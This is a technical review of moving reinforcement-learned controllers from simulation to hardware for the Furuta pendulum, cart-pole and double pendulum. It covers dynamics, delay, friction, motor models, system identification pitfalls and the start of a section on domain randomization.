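# Moving learned controllers from simulation to hardware: robustness evidence from the Furuta pendulum and similar machines

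## The Furuta pendulum and the problem of transfer

The Furuta pendulum, or rotary inverted pendulum, is a laboratory machine in which a motor turns a horizontal arm and a pendulum hangs from a free joint at the arm's end. The controller can move the pendulum only by turning the arm. In the usual task, it first raises the hanging pendulum (swing-up) and then holds it upright (balancing). Katsuhisa Furuta and his colleagues developed the machine at the Tokyo Institute of Technology in 1992, and control laboratories still use it to teach and to test controllers.

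Many recent controllers for machines like this are neural networks that engineers train in simulation, because practice on hardware is slow. Bleher, Heim and Trimpe (2022), in *Learning Fast and Precise Pixel-to-Torque Control*, trained a network directly on a desktop Furuta pendulum, which took about 12 hours, including four spent resetting the machine between attempts. A simulator can supply the same amount of practice faster and without wear. The problem of transfer is that a controller that balances the pendulum every time in simulation may let it fall on the real machine, because the simulator's equations never match the hardware exactly. The Furuta pendulum is convenient for studying this problem because the experimenter can try again within seconds of a fall.

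### The machine and its relatives

The Furuta pendulum is underactuated. It has two joints but only one motor, so a controller cannot command the arm and the pendulum separately. To catch a pendulum that leans to the left, the controller has to drive the arm to the left to bring the pivot back under the weight, even if the arm's target position is to the right. Tedrake (2009), in *The Acrobot and Cart-Pole*, shows for two related machines that one motor is still enough to bring the whole system back to upright from a small displacement, although the controller cannot freely choose the path it takes to get there.

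The machine is also nonlinear, meaning that its response is not proportional to the push. Gravity's torque on the pendulum varies with the sine of the tilt, and the arm's leverage over the pendulum with the cosine, so accelerating the arm has no direct effect when the pendulum is horizontal. The upright position is unstable. Gravity exerts no torque on a perfectly upright pendulum, but the slightest tilt produces a torque that increases the tilt.

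The cart-pole, the textbook version of the problem, has a cart on a straight track instead of a rotating arm. Near upright, linear equations of the same form describe both machines. Further away they differ, because the Furuta pendulum's pivot moves in a circle and the rotation pushes the pendulum outward. The arm also has no end of track to hit, although cables often limit how far it can turn. *Learning and Control in Physically Coupled Dynamical Systems* (Truong, Nguyen and Doan, 2026), for example, ends a training run when the arm has turned 330 degrees.

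A double pendulum has two links, one below the other, that swing in the same vertical plane. It is called a pendubot if the only motor is at the shoulder and an acrobot if the only motor is at the elbow. Gravity acts on both links, while the Furuta pendulum's arm is horizontal and does not tend to fall. The double pendulum matters for the study of transfer because it has a public hardware competition. *Reinforcement Learning for Robust Athletic Intelligence* (2025) describes the RealAIGym project, which publishes open designs for a double pendulum that serves as both acrobot and pendubot. According to *Real-Time Nonlinear MPC via Sequential Quadratic Programming* (2026), entrants in the competition's fourth edition, held in 2026, worked on the physical machines remotely, with limited access and without knowing the machines' parameters.

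### Equations of motion

Let θ be the angle of the arm and α the tilt of the pendulum, with α = 0 when it stands upright. A dot over a symbol means its rate of change, and two dots mean acceleration. In the form that Xu, Tan and Chen (2023), in *Robust Tracking Control for Nonlinear Systems*, use, the equations are

$$(J_a + J_p\sin^2\alpha)\,\ddot\theta = mlr\,\ddot\alpha\cos\alpha - mlr\,\dot\alpha^2\sin\alpha - J_p\,\dot\theta\dot\alpha\sin 2\alpha - b_\theta\dot\theta + \tau$$

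$$J_p\,\ddot\alpha = mlr\,\ddot\theta\cos\alpha + \tfrac{1}{2}J_p\,\dot\theta^2\sin 2\alpha + mgl\sin\alpha - b_\alpha\dot\alpha$$

Here m is the pendulum's mass, l the distance from its pivot to its centre of mass, r the length of the arm and g the acceleration of gravity. J_p is the pendulum's moment of inertia about its pivot. J_a is the arm's moment of inertia, including the pendulum's mass carried at the tip.

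| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| (J_a + J_p sin²α) θ̈ | inertia that the motor has to turn, which grows as the pendulum leans out |
| mlr α̈ cos α and mlr θ̈ cos α | coupling: accelerating one part pushes the other |
| mlr α̇² sin α | centripetal reaction of the swinging pendulum on the arm |
| J_p θ̇α̇ sin 2α | Coriolis term, present only when both parts are turning |
| ½ J_p θ̇² sin 2α | outward fling on the pendulum from the arm's rotation |
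| mgl sin α | gravity |
| b_θ θ̇ and b_α α̇ | viscous friction in the two joints |
| τ | motor torque |

Many published versions of these equations are wrong. Cazzolato and Prime (2011), in *On the Dynamics of the Furuta Pendulum*, surveyed dozens of papers and found only two that included the pendulum's inertia about all three axes, each with a minor error. A common shortcut treats the pendulum as a point mass in some terms, which makes their coefficients a quarter too small for a uniform rod. These terms vanish near upright, so a simulator with this mistake would still model balancing correctly but would model swing-up somewhat inaccurately.

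For balancing it is enough to keep the terms that are proportional to small angles and speeds. Replacing sin α by α and cos α by 1, dropping products of small quantities and solving for the two accelerations gives

$$\ddot\theta = \frac{m^2l^2rg\,\alpha - J_pb_\theta\dot\theta - mlr\,b_\alpha\dot\alpha + J_p\tau}{\Delta}, \qquad \ddot\alpha = \frac{J_a\,mgl\,\alpha - mlr\,b_\theta\dot\theta - J_ab_\alpha\dot\alpha + mlr\,\tau}{\Delta}$$

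with Δ = J_aJ_p − m²l²r². The positive coefficient on α in the second equation is the instability: tilt causes acceleration in the direction of the tilt.

### How fast the pendulum falls

Suppose first that the pivot is fixed. Without friction the second equation of motion reduces to α̈ = (mgl/J_p) α for small tilts. Its solution contains a part that grows as e^{λt}, where λ = √(mgl/J_p) is the growth rate. A uniform rod of length L has l = L/2 and J_p = mL²/3, so

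$$\lambda = \sqrt{\frac{3g}{2L}}$$

The pendulum on the Quanser Qube-Servo 2, a commercial teaching machine, is 12.9 cm long. This gives λ ≈ 10.7 per second, so a small tilt grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 94 milliseconds. Released at rest with a tilt of 1 degree, the rod would reach 10 degrees in about 0.28 seconds. Longer rods are easier to balance because they fall more slowly, and the tilt of a one-metre rod takes 261 milliseconds to grow by the same factor of e.

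The moving arm changes this figure. When the pendulum leans one way its pivot recoils the other way, and the pendulum topples faster. From the linear equations, with a frictionless arm that is free to turn,

$$\lambda^2 = \frac{mgl/J_p}{1 - m^2l^2r^2/(J_aJ_p)}$$

With the parameters that Xu and colleagues list for the Quanser machine, the fraction in the denominator is 0.56. This raises λ² to 262 and the growth rate to 16.2 per second, which means growth by a factor of e every 62 milliseconds. Including their values for friction and for the motor's drag at zero voltage gives a rate in between, about 13.9 per second.

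These times determine how often any controller must act. Bleher and colleagues needed at least 80 motor commands per second to balance the same model of pendulum with a standard linear controller, and they chose 120. At 80 commands per second, a tilt on the frictionless machine can grow by a little over a fifth before the next correction.

### Learned controllers

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a controller by trial and error. The state is the information that determines what the machine will do next; for the Furuta pendulum it consists of the two angles and their rates of change. The action is the motor command, usually a voltage. The policy is the rule, often a neural network, that turns measurements into actions; "learned controller" means the same thing. After each action the training program computes a reward, a number that scores the result, and over many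 attempts it adjusts the policy to collect more of it. Formally, training looks for the policy π with the largest expected return

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^t r_t\right]$$

where r_t is the reward at step t and γ, slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight.

The reward that Bleher and colleagues used shows how little the designer needs to specify. Let p be the size of the pendulum's tilt and q the size of the arm's offset from centre, both as fractions of a half turn. The reward at each step is then

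$$(1 - 0.8\,p - 0.2\,q)^2$$

The controller earns a reward of 1 per step when the pendulum is upright and the arm is centred. The reward drops to 0.81 if the arm is 90 degrees off centre, and to 0.04 if the arm is centred but the pendulum hangs down. The reward formula does not specify how to swing the pendulum up. The discount factor γ was 0.995, so at 120 steps per second a reward 1.7 seconds in the future counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one.

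Practical designs tend to be more elaborate. Truong and colleagues mounted their pendulum on a board that tilts as a second controller steers a marble through a maze. Their policy receives 12 numbers, including the board's tilt. It also receives the three most recent motor commands, because earlier commands may still be taking effect. The reward penalizes motor effort and abrupt changes of command. It also penalizes pendulum speed, but only near upright, to discourage the policy from collecting reward by swinging quickly through the vertical without stopping. They trained the policy entirely in simulation and ran it on the hardware with no further training, which is called zero-shot transfer.

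Three training algorithms recur in this literature. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) runs the current policy, shifts it toward the actions that turned out better than expected, and limits the size of each shift. Soft actor-critic (SAC) learns from stored past experience and adds a bonus for varied actions, which keeps the policy exploring. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) also reuses past experience, but trains one network to estimate the value of each action and a second to output the single action with the highest estimated value. Bleher and colleagues used PPO and found that with large update steps, the network learned to swing the pendulum up sooner but never balanced it reliably.

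### Classical controllers

The usual standard of comparison is a linear controller, which multiplies each measured quantity by a fixed number, its gain, and adds the results:

$$u = -(k_1\theta + k_2\alpha + k_3\dot\theta + k_4\dot\alpha)$$

Proportional-derivative (PD) control takes this form on the Furuta pendulum. The proportional part responds to the angles and the derivative part to their rates of change, and an engineer typically tunes the four gains by hand. The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) has the same form but obtains the gains by calculation. The designer supplies the linearised equations and two sets of weights, Q for errors in the state x and R for motor effort, and standard software finds the gains that minimise

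$$\int_0^\infty \left(x^{T}Qx + u^{T}Ru\right)dt$$

For the Quanser machine, Bleher and colleagues put a weight of 12 on the arm angle, 5 on the pendulum angle, and 1 on each of the two speeds and the voltage.

LQR works only near upright, where the linear equations hold. A controller's region of attraction is the set of starting states from which it brings the pendulum upright. Tedrake points out that LQR, though optimal for the linearised system, does not necessarily have the largest region of attraction. Swing-up therefore needs a second controller, which commonly pumps energy into the pendulum until it has as much as it would have standing upright, and then LQR takes over. The swing-up controller can also be learned. Zhang, Sathuluri and Zimmermann (2023), in *Solving the swing-up and balance task for the Acrobot and Pendubot*, trained a policy with SAC to swing the double pendulum into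 the region of attraction of an LQR controller, which then balanced it. Truong and colleagues trained one network for both swing-up and balancing.

### Two gaps

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a policy's performance in simulation and its performance on hardware:

$$G(\pi) = J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)$$

J can be the return, the share of successful attempts or the time spent upright, as long as both terms use the same measure, starting states and run length. A positive value means that the policy performed worse on the machine than in simulation.

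Terms vary between authors. *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), calls the absolute value of this quantity the performance gap. It reserves "reality gap" for the mismatch between the simulator and the world, measured by comparing the next states and sensor readings that each produces. The distinction is useful because the mismatch is a property of the simulator alone, while G also depends on the policy, so two policies trained in one simulator can lose very different amounts of performance. The survey adds that an exact simulator is neither achievable nor necessary, since a policy can be insensitive to the errors that remain. *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality* (2025) notes that, for systems with random disturbances, a simulator that predicts better does not reliably lead to better performance on the real system.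 Its method therefore adjusts the simulator's parameters to improve the resulting policy's real performance, whether or not the simulator's predictions also improve.

The robustness gap concerns how much trouble a policy can take. Pick one kind of disturbance or model error, such as extra mass on the pendulum, and increase it until the policy no longer meets its requirement. If ρ is the largest amount that the policy withstands, the robustness gap is

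$$\rho_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - \rho_{\text{real}}(\pi)$$

A controller's robustness has a separate value for each kind of disturbance. The definition of robustness is much less settled than that of performance, but researchers do measure the two separately. *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception* (2026), a study of a robot boat that collects floating waste, measures the sim-to-real gap in field trials and tests robustness by perturbing each part of the control problem in turn. It also warns that even a robust policy may fail to transfer.

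A policy can show no sim-to-real gap in success rate and still be close to failure. Suppose, as an invented example, that a policy in simulation keeps the pendulum up until the motor is 20 per cent weaker than in the nominal model, which is the simulator's equations with their default parameter values. The real motor is 12 per cent weaker than the nominal one. The policy still balances in every attempt, so the gap in success rate is zero. But the machine has already used up most of the tolerance, and the pendulum will fall if the motor loses about 9 per cent of its current strength.

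### Why the best policy for one model can fail on another

Training in simulation maximises J for one model, or for whatever set of models the designer chose. A policy's score on that model contains no information about its score on a neighbouring one, and the pendulum offers a simple case. Near upright, leaving the arm's position out of account, the tilt obeys

$$\ddot\alpha = \lambda^2\alpha - bu$$

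where b is the strength of the motor's effect. Under PD control, u = k_pα + k_dα̇, the pendulum stays up if k_d is positive and bk_p is greater than λ². Now let the reward be one point for every step spent upright. For small starting tilts, a gain k_p that exceeds the minimum by 5 per cent earns full marks, and so does one that exceeds it by 100 per cent. Both are optimal. On a machine whose motor is 6 per cent weaker than the model's, the first drops the pendulum and the second does not.

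Whether an optimised controller is fragile depends on what its objective leaves out. For example, LQR with a cost that penalises almost only motor effort gives a gain twice the minimum needed to keep the pendulum upright, so the motor could lose nearly half its strength before the pendulum fell.

Optimisation can also favour policies that transfer badly. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy may reach a high score by exploiting inaccuracies in the simulator that are absent on the hardware. For instance, the frictionless model of the Furuta pendulum in *RT-HCP* (2025) leaves out joint friction, motor delay and the drag of the sensor cable, so a policy trained on it would not be penalised for relying on instant motor response.

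Picking the policy that scores best in simulation tends to overstate how well it will do on the real machine, even when the simulator's errors average out to zero. Suppose two policies would each score 50 on the machine, and errors in the simulator's parameters make each simulated score, independently and with equal chance, 10 too high or 10 too low. The designer keeps the policy with the higher simulated score, and that score averages 55. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls this average overstatement the simulation optimization bias and shows that it is never negative. A positive sim-to-real gap is therefore normally to be expected, even with a carefully measured simulator.

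*Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement learning* (2018) reworks a classic example by the control theorist John Doyle of how small a model error can destabilize a system. The controller is exactly optimal, but it has to estimate the state from noisy measurements. An actuator 0.1 per cent stronger than the model's, or 2 per cent weaker, makes the system unstable. LQR with every state measured has guaranteed stability margins that rule out such fragility, so the problem comes from adding the estimator. The example is relevant to the Furuta pendulum because its sensors typically measure angles, and the controller has to work out the speeds.

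*Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) gives a more reassuring result for linear systems. It proves that if the model error is small enough, the controller computed from the wrong model still stabilises the true system, and the performance loss is at most proportional to the square of the error. This is consistent with Doyle's example, because the error a system can tolerate depends on the system, and in his it is tiny. I expect most desktop pendulums to tolerate much larger errors. Neither result covers neural network policies trained with PPO or SAC, so their tolerance has to be measured.

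## How the physical pendulum differs from its simulation

On a physical pendulum, encoders read the joint angles, software estimates the speeds, and a computer calculates a command and sends it to the motor, which produces torque. The torque moves an arm that has friction, loose gears and often a trailing cable. A basic simulator leaves most of this out. It gives the policy exact angles and speeds, and the policy's commands take effect at once. The table lists the main errors in the order a signal meets them in the control loop.

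| Source of error | Sign in a recorded trajectory | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder resolution | The angle changes in equal steps, like a staircase | Turn the joint slowly by hand and note the smallest change |
| Speed estimated from angles | The speed jumps between a few fixed values, or lags if the software smooths it | Compare it with the slope of a smooth curve drawn through the recorded angles afterwards |
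| Computation and communication delay | The real motion has the same shape as the simulated one but comes later | Send both the same commands and find the time shift that aligns the curves |
| Motor response | Small commands produce no motion, and acceleration fades as the arm speeds up | Apply a series of constant voltages and record acceleration and top speed |
| Stiction (extra friction at standstill) | The arm sticks at each reversal, then jumps | Raise the voltage slowly until the arm moves |
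| Backlash (free play in the gears) | The motor reverses and the arm follows only after a short gap | Hold the motor still and rock the arm by hand |
| Wrong masses or lengths | The hanging pendulum swings faster or slower than in simulation | Weigh the parts and time the swings |
| Cable drag | The arm creeps toward one angle, or slows differently in different positions | Push the unpowered arm from several angles and record how it stops |

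### Angles and speeds

An encoder divides a full turn into a fixed number of positions. Bantel (2023), in *Simulation meets Real-World*, used a Quanser cart-pole whose encoders have 4,096 positions of 0.088 degrees each. Böhm, Pounds and Chapman (2025), in *Low-cost Real-world Implementation of the Swing-up Pendulum for Deep Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, chose a cheaper encoder with 1,024 positions of 0.35 degrees each. The reading doesn't change while the pendulum moves within one position, so the pendulum has always tipped a little before the controller can respond. So even a good controller tends to leave the pendulum rocking slightly.

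The encoder's zero may also be off. Suppose the encoder reads ε when the pendulum is exactly upright. The linear controller described earlier applies no torque only when k₁θ + k₂ε = 0, so the arm settles away from its target by k₂/k₁ times ε. If k₂ is ten times k₁, an error of half a degree moves the arm by 5 degrees. The engineer can find ε by letting the pendulum hang at rest, where the reading should be half a turn from upright.

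The software estimates the speeds by dividing the difference between successive angles by the time between them. With 1,024 positions and readings 20 ms apart, the smallest nonzero speed this can give is 17.6 degrees per second. Reading the encoder every 5 ms makes that minimum four times larger. Böhm and colleagues average the last three speeds, which reduces noise but adds delay. The average describes the motion one and a half intervals ago, compared with half an interval for a single difference. *Learning Physically Consistent Lagrangian Control Models Without Acceleration Measurements* (2025) estimates the speeds of a real Furuta pendulum with a smoothing filter whose settings imply a lag of about 16 ms for slow movements.

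### Delay

Even a controller that computes instantly acts on old information, because it reads the sensors once per interval Δt and holds each command until the next. If a command takes effect r intervals after the reading, the average age of the reading while the command acts is

$$\left(r + \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\Delta t$$

With r = 1 and Δt = 20 ms, this is 30 ms. An uncorrected tilt of the Quanser pendulum grows exponentially at a rate of about 13.9 per second, including the effects of friction and motor drag, so it increases by about 50% in that time.

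Computation can add much more delay. *RT-HCP* timed four learning methods on a real Furuta pendulum that needed a command every 20 ms. The fastest took 16 ms per decision and the slowest, a planning method called PETS, took 156 ms. To avoid gaps between commands, the slower methods computed several at a time and the machine carried them out from a buffer. PETS predicted the pendulum's motion better than another planner that took 47 ms per decision, but only the faster of the two got the pendulum upright.

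Network delay is harder to model because it varies. *Tracking Control for a Spherical Pendulum via Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2023) models it as a probability distribution in which 90.5 per cent of readings arrive without added delay and the rest arrive one to four simulation steps late. The simulator also drops some of the queued readings, because the measured losses seemed to coincide with delays.

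Böhm and colleagues built their pendulum to study delay. They presented it at a conference in 2022 and posted the paper in 2025. A hobby servo turns the arm, and a microcontroller exchanges messages with the training computer over WiFi. Each control step takes about 60 ms. The microcontroller sends readings and carries out commands on separate schedules, so the age of a reading varies, and the policy can receive that age as an input. The paper does not break down the delay by sensor, network and servo.

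Two standard algorithms, deep Q-network (DQN), which chooses from a short list of actions, and TD3, a refinement of DDPG, learned the task in a simulator with 60 ms steps and no delay. Both failed to learn it when trained on the physical machine. They also failed in a second simulator, where the pendulum kept moving for a random 0, 5 or 10 ms after each reading. This suggests that delay was part of the problem, but the second simulator also used 30 ms steps instead of 60 ms, so the comparison does not isolate delay. A DQN with a memory of earlier readings did learn on the hardware, and it swung the pendulum up in 1.4 seconds.

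A fixed delay is easy to measure. In *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026), the experimenters sent a 16-joint robot hand a 30-second signal of varying frequency, replayed the commands in a delay-free simulator and shifted the curves until they matched. Commands took 12.6 ms to act, and joint readings were 4.9 ms old. Adding both delays to the simulator reduced the typical difference between real and simulated joint angles from 1.14 to 0.45 degrees. A similar replay in *A Minimalist Retargeting-Guided Reinforcement Learning Recipe for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) showed a robot lagging its simulation by 30 to 60 ms, which would be a serious delay for a desktop pendulum.

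### Oscillation and chaos

Delay and rounding can make the pendulum fall, but they can also leave it moving around the upright position without settling. Abbasciano, Endrész and colleagues (2026) found this motion on a Furuta pendulum under PD control in *Data-Driven Modeling of Global Bifurcations and Chaos in a Mechanical System*. They first simulated delay without rounding, keeping the gains fixed and lengthening the sampling interval. Each command acted one interval late, so the average delay was one and a half intervals.

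At a sampling interval of 25 ms, the pendulum could no longer stand still, but it did not fall. It wobbled quasi-periodically, with two frequencies whose combined motion never exactly repeats. Beyond about 31.4 ms, the wobble continued only if the pendulum started close enough to it. From other starting states, the pendulum fell away and ended up circling at a steady tilt. By about 31.7 ms, only 0.3 ms longer, no stable wobble remained and the pendulum fell. The average delay was then about 47 ms, a third of the 143 ms that a tilt of this 30 cm pendulum takes to grow by a factor of e with the pivot fixed. The exact limit depends on the gains, and a later section treats it as the delay margin.

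Abbasciano and colleagues then rounded the measurements and commands in the 25 ms simulation. The pendulum followed the earlier wobble for a while and then moved irregularly within a small region around upright. They call this microchaos, meaning small motion in which two almost identical starts soon lead to different paths. The physical machine behaved the same way, though with a sampling interval of 20 ms and different gains. Its Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which neighbouring paths separate, was 0.134, and any positive value indicates chaos.

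An engineer can easily mistake microchaos for sensor noise in a recording. Adding random noise to the simulator may then produce the right amount of movement for the wrong reason, and the simulated movement will not change correctly with the controller's gains. A better test is to change the sampling interval or the encoder resolution on the machine. If the movement is microchaos, its size should change too.

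### Motor, friction, masses and cable

A simulator that treats voltage as torque makes the motor too strong at speed. A turning motor generates a voltage that opposes the supply, called back-EMF, and the usual equation, which RT-HCP also includes, is

$$\tau = \frac{k_t\,(V - k_m\dot\theta)}{R_m}$$

where V is the voltage, R_m the motor's resistance, and k_t and k_m are motor constants. Torque falls as the arm speeds up, and at zero voltage the motor acts as a brake if the driver lets current flow. The effect is largest during swing-up, when the arm moves fastest.

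Real motors also deviate from this equation at small commands. Bantel applied a series of command levels to the cart-pole's motor, calculated the force from the cart's acceleration and corrected it for friction. The force varied nonlinearly with the command, and the smallest commands did not move the cart. One policy had learned to use forces of 0 to 4 newtons in equal steps. It worked with motor levels of 0, 100, 150, 200 and 250, which Bantel had matched to those forces by eye. With evenly spaced levels, the same policy did much worse and sometimes let the pole fall.

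Viscous friction, which is proportional to speed, shrinks a hanging pendulum's small swings by a constant fraction each time, while dry friction, which has a constant size, shrinks them by a constant amount. Bantel found that viscous friction described the pole well. After a push by hand, the unpowered cart slowed at a roughly constant rate, which indicates dry friction on the track.

Bantel, Domanski and Pflüger (2024) used this measurement in a simulator, released in *High-Fidelity Simulation of a Cartpole for Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning* as a replacement for the standard frictionless cart-pole. It adds friction, air resistance and the nonlinear motor force, and the user can choose how much detail to include. In the thesis, Bantel compared versions of the simulator by testing ten policies from each on the real machine and dividing the real reward by the simulated one. Dry friction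 on the cart gave a closer match than a smoothed version of it, and adding the pole's friction improved the match further. Making cart friction proportional to speed did very badly, probably because it leaves almost no friction at the low speeds of balancing.

Swing-up benefited most from adding the measured friction and force curve to the simulator. Policies trained in the basic simulator mostly failed to get the real pole upright within ten seconds, while a policy trained with these additions did so in under five. *Real-Time Model Predictive Control for the Swing-Up Problem* (2025) also reports that dry friction strongly affected the stability of a simulated double pendulum.

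Backlash matters most when the pendulum is near upright, where the motor keeps reversing. During each reversal, the motor turns through the free play and the arm receives no torque, so the pendulum tips further before the correction takes effect. If the arm's encoder is on the motor side of the gears, the recorded arm angle will not show the free play, and the hand test in the table will need a pointer or a second sensor on the arm.

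Masses and lengths are the easiest errors to remove. With the arm clamped, the small swings of a hanging pendulum have a period of

$$T = 2\pi\sqrt{\frac{J_p}{mgl}} = \frac{2\pi}{\lambda}$$

where λ is the growth rate of the upright pendulum with a fixed pivot. Timing a few dozen swings therefore measures how fast the pendulum falls. The 12.9 cm Quanser pendulum should take 0.59 seconds per swing. The period does not give the mass, since a heavier pendulum of the same shape swings at the same rate, so the engineer needs a scale as well.

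The cable to the pendulum's encoder is a less obvious source of error. On the RT-HCP machine, it added damping and tension, particularly in large swings. A cable that twists as the arm turns acts like a weak, uneven spring. Its force depends on the arm's position, so an ordinary friction term cannot reproduce it.

The simulator's arithmetic can also be wrong. The standard cart-pole program updates positions with the speeds from the previous time step, which slowly adds energy. When Bantel ran it with a time step of 20 ms, the hanging pole rose to upright with no motor force. Using the newly calculated speeds fixed the problem. A quick check is to release the simulated pendulum without friction or control and see whether its energy stays constant.

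### One algorithm, two models

In *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Tran (2025) examined what happens when a simulator omits some of these effects. They trained two policies for a laboratory cart-pole, one on a detailed model and one on a linear model. Both were trained with REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that runs the current policy and makes the actions from successful attempts more likely. The detailed model included friction at the cart and hinge, the motor's rotational inertia and the full nonlinear equations. The linear model left out both frictions and the rotational inertia of the motor and pole. Both models included the back-EMF.

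The policies had the same network design and reward, which was one point for every 10 ms with the cart within 0.2 metres of the centre and the pole within 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of upright. Training ended when a policy lasted 19.5 seconds, which both did. The linear-trained policy even balanced the pole in the detailed simulation, where the only warning was that the cart strayed slightly beyond its 0.2-metre limit.

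In the laboratory, Xu and Tran ran each policy five times. The linear-trained policy performed as follows, without anyone disturbing the pole:

| Run | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 | The pole fell within 5 seconds |
| 2 | The cart ran off the track after about 4 seconds |
| 3 and 4 | The pole stayed up for more than 40 seconds, but the cart and pole shook constantly |
| 5 | The pole balanced for about 15 seconds, then the cart drifted ever further and finally left the track |

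The policy trained on the detailed model balanced the pole and recovered from taps that tilted it by up to about 14 degrees. Although the machine is symmetric, the policy recovered more slowly from clockwise taps because nothing in the training required the network to treat the two directions alike.

Five runs per policy is a small sample. If the policies were equally good, all three failures would occur with the linear-trained one by chance about one time in twelve. Xu and Tran also tested only one policy per model, so luck in training may explain part of the difference. The constant shaking in runs 3 and 4 makes the result more convincing than the failure count alone would.

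To find the cause of the failures, Xu and Tran calculated how much a small change in each of 12 parameters would alter the detailed model's motion under each policy. Cart friction, which the linear model omits, ranked fifth for the linear-trained policy and ninth for the other. The back-EMF constant ranked second and fifth, respectively. Hinge friction and motor inertia ranked near the bottom for both, so leaving them out probably did little harm. Xu and Tran conclude that the missing cart friction may be one of the main reasons for the failures. Their parameter values support this, since back-EMF resists the cart with about 7.7 newtons for each metre per second of speed and friction with 5.4, which means the linear model lacked about 40 per cent of the cart's total drag.

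They also estimated the region of attraction by simulating 80,979 starting states for 40 seconds each. A run counted as a success if the pole finished within 0.05 radians of upright and the cart never strayed more than 0.2 metres.

| Policy trained on | Simulated on | Successful starts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Linear model | 33% |
| Linear model | Detailed model | 20% |
| Detailed model | Detailed model | 57% |

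The percentages are useful only for comparison, because Xu and Tran concentrated the starting states around earlier successes. On the detailed model, the linear-trained policy succeeded from about a third as many starting states as the other policy. Simulation could therefore have shown this weakness before the laboratory runs, but only with a better model and a wider range of starting states than the training used.

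### Which error to model first

The sensitivity ranking alone does not settle what to work on. Gravity ranked first for the linear-trained policy, yet its value is known almost exactly. A rough estimate of how much an uncertain parameter p matters is

$$\left|\frac{\partial J}{\partial p}\right|\,\Delta p$$

the sensitivity of the policy's score J multiplied by the uncertainty Δp. Pole length ranked first for the detailed-trained policy, but a ruler makes its uncertainty small. Cart friction ranked lower and is much harder to pin down, so it may deserve more work.

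If the simulator lacks an effect entirely, the engineer can add it at a plausible size and rerun the trained policy. If 20 ms of delay makes the simulated pendulum fall and a realistic amount of hinge friction changes nothing, delay is the effect to address first. The rankings changed with the policy in Xu and Tran's analysis, so the test has to use the trained policy and be repeated after retraining. It also needs large disturbances and varied starting states, because the problem did not show up in their easy simulated runs.

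On a new Furuta pendulum, it makes sense to measure the masses, lengths, delay and motor response first, since this takes little time, and then to work on arm friction. The most damaging error varies from machine to machine. Böhm and colleagues tried three brands of servo, and a policy trained on one did not work on the others. If a policy gives rapid, jerky commands in simulation, that is another reason to check the motor model early. *The Open Ant* (2026) describes a legged robot whose policy used such motions to move forward in simulation, but they did not work on the hardware. The usual remedy for errors that remain uncertain after measurement is domain randomization, the subject of the next section.

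### Why a good fit can mislead

System identification estimates a model's parameters from recorded motion, and one recording can supply many parameters at once. For example, *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fits a robot arm's friction, rotor inertia and motor delay together and reaches a typical joint error of under 2 degrees. But a small error does not prove that each parameter is right, because one wrong value can compensate for another.

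Bantel estimated physical parameters from pairs of successive states of the real cart-pole and the command between them. Some of the estimates were physically impossible, including a negative mass and negative cart friction, and the pole's friction was wrong by a factor of more than a thousand. Bantel does not identify the cause. One likely contributor is that the state changes little in the 20 ms between states, so errors in the estimated speeds can outweigh the effect of a parameter.

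A negative mass is at least easy to notice. A missing effect can also hide behind a believable number, and delay is a good example. Take the simplified pendulum α̈ = λ²α − bu under PD control, u = k_pα + k_dα̇. If each command acts late by a short time δ, then approximately

$$\ddot\alpha = \lambda^2\alpha - bu + b\delta k_p\,\dot\alpha + b\delta k_d\,\ddot\alpha$$

The third term on the right has the form of friction with the wrong sign, so a model without delay can match the recording if the fit makes friction too low. For the 12.9 cm pendulum with a fixed pivot, twice the minimum gain and a delay of 20 ms, this false friction is −4.6 per second. If real friction is larger than 4.6 per second, the fitted value is still positive and looks reasonable. If a new policy then doubles the gain, the real effect of the delay doubles but the friction in the simulator does not change, so the simulated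 pendulum is steadier than the real one.

Recordings of ordinary balancing also cannot separate the motor's strength from gravity and friction, because a fixed linear controller's command is always the same combination of tilt and speed. Increasing b by any amount s gives the same motion if λ² increases by sk_p and the friction coefficient decreases by sk_d. The engineer can avoid this by adding a test signal to the motor command. Recordings of the unpowered pendulum avoid it too, but they contain no information about how the motor responds to voltage.

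It is safest to measure each effect separately where possible, as Bantel did with better results, and to fit only the rest. The engineer should then test the model on recordings with different gains and larger motions, and plot its errors against speed, arm angle and time since the last reversal. Errors that grow with arm angle suggest that the cable is the cause, while errors that cluster after reversals suggest stiction or backlash.

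A learned correction can account for effects that are hard to write as equations. RT-HCP adds a small neural network to its frictionless model, and the combined model predicted the real pendulum better than two purely data-driven ones. But the network can fit the effects of a delay missing from the model, just as a friction coefficient can, and its corrections may be wrong for motions outside the recordings. A new policy is likely to produce such motions, so the engineer needs to record the machine again under that policy and recheck the model.

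## Training a controller to tolerate an inaccurate simulation

Careful measurement reduces a simulator's errors but never removes all of them. Friction changes as a motor warms up, and cable drag depends on how the cable lies. Engineers therefore also train policies to tolerate such errors. They can vary the simulator during training, train against the worst disturbances they consider plausible, give the policy more information, or adjust the policy afterwards on the machine.

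### Averaging over many simulators

In domain randomization, the training program draws new values for the simulator's parameters, such as masses, lengths and friction, before each attempt. In the basic version the policy does not receive these values, so it has to learn behaviour that works for most of them. Write p for the parameters, ν for the distribution they come from, and φ for the numbers that describe that distribution, usually a mean and a spread for each parameter. Training then looks for the policy

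$$\pi^*_\phi = \arg\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{p\sim\nu(\phi)}\left[J(\pi,p)\right]$$

where J(π, p) is the policy's expected return in a simulator with parameters p.

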